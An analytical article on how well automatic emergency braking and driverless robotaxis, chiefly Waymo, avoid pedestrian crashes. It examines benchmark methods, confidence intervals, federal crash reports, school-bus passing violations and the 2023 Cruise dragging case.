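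Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, studied Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022 using induced exposure, a method that doesn't need mileage data. It assumes that AEB doesn't change how often other drivers run into the back of a car, so those crashes indicate how much the cars are driven. Cars with pedestrian AEB hit 438 pedestrians and were rear-ended 1,361 times, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it hit 1,690 pedestrians and were rear-ended 4,206 times, a ratio of 0.40. The ratio is 20% lower with AEB.

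This assumption may be wrong, because a car that brakes hard by itself could be more likely to be hit from behind. If AEB raised the number of such crashes by 10%, the true reduction would be about 12%.

| Condition | Cicchino, United States | Amin and colleagues, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrian crashes | 27% fewer | 20% fewer (±10) |
| Daylight | 32% fewer | 20% fewer (±12) |
| Darkness | 33% fewer under street lights, including dawn and dusk; no change without them | 17% fewer (±18) |
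| Slower roads | 32% fewer at limits up to 25 mph (40 km/h), 34% fewer at 30 to 35 mph | 20% fewer (±13) at limits up to 50 km/h |
| Fast roads | No change at limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | 20% fewer (±29) at limits of 60 km/h or more |
| Turns and intersections | No change when the car was turning | 34% fewer (±16) at intersections |

The Swedish estimates for darkness and fast roads are smaller than their margins of error, so the reductions could be due to chance. They therefore don't contradict the American finding of no effect. The intersection figure also covers cars driving straight through. Both studies leave the benefit in doubt on dark, fast roads, where many pedestrians die.

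A much larger American study, MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, found a smaller effect. It linked records of 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.1 million crashes in 16 states, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, a group that includes cyclists, scooter riders and wheelchair users, who may be harder for the system to recognise. AEB was much better at avoiding cars than people, cutting rear-end crashes by 49%.

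The Swedish team also found that pedestrians hit by cars with AEB were hurt as badly as those hit by cars without it. Amin and colleagues suggest that the system either prevented the crash or did not brake at all. Another possible explanation is that AEB mostly prevents slow, mild crashes, so the remaining ones are more severe on average, which could hide the benefit of braking before impact. The injury comparison used hospital reports on 713 pedestrians.

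Simulation studies that Amin and colleagues cite predicted that pedestrian AEB would cut the risk of serious injury by more than 80%. The measured reductions were 9 to 27%, which is a reason not to treat test results as a forecast. The cars in the studies that measured those reductions are mostly older than the ones that did better in AAA's recent night tests, but even the newer systems are inconsistent. AASHTO Journal reports that high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some of AAA's night tests and stopped the systems from detecting the pedestrian at all in others.

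### Seven crashes against 93

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, so researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts 7 crashes in that distance that injured a pedestrian, and estimates that human drivers would have had about 93. That is 93% fewer, or one every 39 million miles instead of every 2.9 million.

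The 7 crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires every operator of automated vehicles to file. Waymo lists the reports it counted, so anyone can check them, but only Waymo can verify the mileage. A crash counts if anyone claims an injury, however slight. The Santa Monica collision, after which the girl reported minor injuries, should therefore be one of the 7, and it would count the same as a crash that fractured someone's skull.

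Waymo calculates the 93 in five steps:

1. It counts the passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It divides that count by the miles that passenger vehicles drove on the same kinds of road.
3. It adjusts the rate to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.
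5. It multiplies the result by its own mileage.

Adjusting the human crash rate for where a fleet drives can greatly change the comparison. Suppose human drivers injure pedestrians in 0.6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 0.2 in the suburbs. If 20% of their miles are in the centre, their city average is 0.28. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.48. Comparing it with the city average would make it look worse than it is.

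The fourth step corrects for injury crashes that never reach the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. Operators of automated vehicles have to report every injury crash, so a comparison with police records alone would make human drivers look safer than they are. The correction divides the police count by 0.68, the share of crashes that police know about, so a benchmark of 93 contains about 63 reported crashes and 30 estimated ones. The 32% is a national figure for all injury crashes, and Waymo accepts that the true share may differ between cities. It may also be lower for pedestrians, whose injuries are often worse than those of people in cars. Without the correction, the reduction would be 89%.

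The benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark understates the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove the same hours.

The human benchmark also describes the average driver, so a 93% reduction does not by itself show that a Waymo is as safe as the careful and competent driver in British law. Waymo argues that the average is the right benchmark for measuring the effect of replacing ordinary driving, and says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers alone.

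### Why the count ignores fault

Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, on the grounds that fault is a legal question. For pedestrian errors, a stronger reason is that excluding crashes that were the pedestrian's fault would remove the cases in which a vehicle's response to an error matters. Judgments of fault would also rest on different evidence for human-driven and automated vehicles, since the police often have only the driver's account of a crash involving a human driver, while an automated vehicle records its own crashes.

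The drawback is that the count includes crashes the vehicle could not have prevented. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach. A Waymo had been yielding to a pedestrian and then stopped for a car entering the road. The car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Under Waymo's method, such a crash counts against its car.

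Ignoring fault also makes it hard to see why the number of pedestrian crashes is so low. A vehicle that always yielded to people who cross correctly, but did no better than a human driver when someone made an error, would have fewer crashes, but probably not this few. Kusano and colleagues found that police listed the driver as having failed to yield in 26% of minor US urban crashes with people crossing the road. Preventing all of those and no others would leave about 69 of the 93 expected crashes. Even if police had missed half of the drivers' failures, about 45 would remain, compared with the 7 that occurred.

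Most of the reduction must therefore come from crashes in which the driver was not recorded as failing to yield. Many of these probably involved a pedestrian's error or violation, though others involved speeding or a driver who was not looking. This is the best evidence so far, though indirect, that automated vehicles cope better with pedestrians' errors than human drivers do.

### What a count of seven can show

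With so few crashes, chance matters. The usual way to allow for it is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. If a fleet's long-run average over this distance is m crashes, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

The 95% confidence interval for a count of 7 crashes runs from 2.8 to 14.4. A fleet with a long-run average of 14.4 would have 7 or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and one with an average of 2.8 would have 7 or more only 2.5% of the time. An average in this range would be a reduction of 84% to 97% from 93.

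Chance alone cannot explain the difference from human drivers, since the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the two rates to plausibly be equal. The interval does not account for errors in the benchmark, and it is valid only if the software's safety stays the same. Most of the mileage is recent, but it combines many software versions, so a new version that handled pedestrians worse could take months to show up in the total.

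The record provides almost no evidence about pedestrian deaths because it covers too few miles. US drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024 and drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which is about 2.2 deaths per billion miles. At that rate, drivers would kill an average of 0.6 pedestrians over 271 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a better than even chance of killing nobody. A fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than the national average. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

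### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Waymos without a human driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas.

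This method needs no estimate of unreported crashes, but it depends on the researchers' judgement. To avoid favouring Waymo, they counted every "maybe" as a yes. But they took the mileage from Waymo, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

In San Francisco, the reduction was only 35%. That figure comes from 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be between about 4% and 58%. The figure for human drivers covers Oakland and the surrounding suburbs as well as San Francisco, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where the streets are busier.

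In Waymo's own comparison for San Francisco, its vehicles had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS figure for the whole region is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference, and most of the rest probably comes from weighting the benchmark towards dense streets. The weighting is reasonable, but the size of the reduction depends on it.

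The IIHS study has very little evidence on pedestrians. Waymo's driverless cars had one police-reportable pedestrian crash, compared with about 4.2 expected for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about an 8% chance of at most one such crash.

Across all companies, including vehicles with a safety driver on board, the reports contained 39 contacts with pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues judged that 33 of these were too minor for anyone to report. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 2 of the remaining 6. In the other 4, the pedestrian ran into the vehicle or more than one vehicle was involved.

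The study's data on human drivers is much more useful. It includes 18,723 vehicles that hit pedestrians in 222 billion miles, or 0.084 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 23 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The table compares Waymo's 7 crashes with this and other benchmarks.

| Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
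| Waymo's own | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Waymo's own, if every human-driven car had AEB that cut these crashes by 27% | 68 | 90% | 79 to 96% |
| Waymo's own, without the correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% | 77 to 96% |
| IIHS's region-wide rate, uncorrected | 23 | 69% | 37 to 88% |

The comparison in the last row is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. It compares every injury alleged against Waymo with police-reported crashes only, and busy streets with whole urban areas. It also applies rates from 2021 to 2024 to later driving, some of it in Atlanta, which the IIHS study did not cover. Even so, Waymo's cars hit significantly fewer pedestrians, though how many fewer is less certain.

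*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers, found significantly fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles.

### Pitfalls in the federal reports

Waymo's figures and the IIHS study rely on reports that the operators write. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort 2,450 of these reports by crash type, then compared the mix with that of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. The comparison shows which types make up a larger or smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers, but not how often automated vehicles crash.

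The operators' wording affected the results. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the written descriptions. Jang instructed the model to consider only which vehicle hit which and to ignore blame, but it still followed the operator's framing. Researchers should therefore use the recorded points of contact where they exist and treat the description as one party's account.

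The descriptions also omit relevant details. Jang's rules counted any crash with police involvement as reportable. Yet among crashes whose forms named a police agency, the model classed 47% as not reportable, almost always because the description did not mention the police. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of descriptions, so they may have missed some crashes too.

In the study's own check, the federal forms noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 68% of those judged reportable. If those shares apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them. This rough correction would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than that of human drivers, instead of 68%.

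Operators also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver when its cars drive themselves, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, always entered a remote operator. Selecting only the reports marked "none" therefore gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and omits every driverless Cruise crash.

Two other factors can distort comparisons of crash severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while only the other vehicle was towed in 159, largely because companies collect a car that cannot continue by itself even if the damage is slight. Towing is therefore a poor sign of a serious crash. About half of the driverless vehicles were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in injury rates between automated and human-driven crashes. It does not affect the count of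 injured pedestrians, who are outside the car.

### What the totals leave out

Waymo's record does not show that other companies' vehicles are safe. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the others do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Among police-reportable crashes without a human driver on board, Cruise had two with pedestrians and Waymo had one, but that comparison means little without Cruise's mileage. Waymo's total also excludes driving with a safety driver on board, so it would not include a crash like the one in Tempe, where an Uber test vehicle killed a woman.

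The totals exclude near-crashes, so they leave out the disputed case with the toddler in San Francisco. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way, falls and breaks a wrist is not counted, and usually would not be in police data on human drivers either.

The reports also omit whether the pedestrian looked, misjudged a gap or crossed on red. To measure how well a vehicle handles each error, researchers would need to know how often people make that error in front of it. Waymo's cars record this on every trip. If the company published how many people stepped out within, say, 2 seconds of its cars, and how hard the cars braked, outsiders could directly judge how the cars respond to errors.

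Waymo's record also depends on where it drives. Its five service areas have little snow, and the benchmark excludes freeway driving. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo drives on slower streets. Because its fleet mostly serves city centres, it has probably driven little on the dark, fast roads where many US pedestrian deaths occur, although 41% of its police-reportable crashes happened in the dark.

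Automated vehicles may be particularly weak in low light. Jang cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) in which vehicles with some automation crashed about five times as often at dawn and dusk as human-driven vehicles in matched conditions. The sample included cars with driver assistance, which a person still has to supervise, so the result may not apply to driverless cars. But if driverless cars do have this weakness, a total that combines all hours would not show it.

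### Passing stopped school buses

A vehicle can repeatedly do something dangerous without adding to the crash count. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may cross in front of it, hidden from passing traffic. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that its cars were passing such buses.

Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded 6. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fault that could cause this. It told NHTSA that it had finished installing the fix on 17 November.

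On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened its query into whether the software fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after the fix. The public version of the document does not give the number, and opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026. A car is cited only if an officer or a camera catches it, so the lack of citations does not show that there were no violations.

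The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. Waymo drove about four fifths of its total mileage between February 2025 and June 2026, so its cars were meeting far more buses than before. If they met three times as many buses after the fix and illegally passed twice as many, the rate of illegal passing per bus would have fallen by a third. But incidents continued, so the fix did not eliminate the problem. To judge its effect, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the fix, and how many they passed illegally.

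Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A small number of violations would probably cause no collisions, even if each was dangerous. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta would have had about a 2.5% chance of causing a collision. Counting how often a vehicle breaks a rule that protects hidden children would therefore reveal the fault much earlier than waiting for injuries.

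### The pedestrian under a Cruise car

Counting crashes also gives every injury the same weight, even if the vehicle makes it worse after the impact. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further.

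Few drivers could have avoided the first contact, since the woman landed directly in front of the car. Almost any driver would then have known that she was underneath and not moved the car. The software did not recognise where she was, and the car moved. A total that ignores fault counts the whole event as one injury crash, as it would if the car had stopped and stayed still. Developers should therefore test separately whether a vehicle can detect that it has hit a person, locate that person, and judge whether moving is safe. A track test that ends when the car touches the dummy cannot show any of these abilities.

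Cruise also did not fully report the crash to NHTSA, and it later reached a settlement with the agency. It stopped driverless operation in the month of the crash. Cruise's first account left out the dragging, which is the strongest argument for checking operators' reports of serious crashes against video or police records.

### When the car behind does not stop

Yielding to a pedestrian can cause a rear-end crash if the driver behind is too close or not paying attention. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which a human driver hit the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely.

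Crashes like this do not appear in the pedestrian figures, because Teoh and colleagues coded a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched one. They put a rear-end crash behind a yielding car in a different category, so measuring the full effect of a vehicle's caution around pedestrians requires both categories.

Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected of human drivers. This 48% reduction is the smallest for any crash type for which Waymo gives injury figures, and rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The other vehicle usually hits the Waymo, as it did in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study. Human drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended other cars, but with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance.

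There is therefore no sign that cautious braking has made rear-end crashes more common overall. But none of the published totals show how many of these crashes happened while a car was yielding to a pedestrian, so they could miss a rise in that small group.

How hard an automated vehicle brakes makes a large difference to the driver behind. Suppose the vehicle and a following car are both travelling at 50 km/h, 1 s apart, and the following driver takes 1.5 s to respond. If the automated vehicle makes an emergency stop at 7 m/s², the following car hits it at about 35 km/h, even if its driver brakes just as hard. If the automated vehicle detects the pedestrian early and brakes at 2 m/s², the following driver can stop 2 m behind it by braking at about 2.5 m/s².

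When someone steps out at the last moment, the vehicle should brake as hard as it needs to, even if the car behind might hit it, because seat belts and bodywork protect the people in both cars but not the pedestrian. However, a vehicle that often makes emergency stops for pedestrians is probably recognising them too late or approaching too fast, and this may show up in its rear-end crashes before it shows up in its pedestrian crashes.
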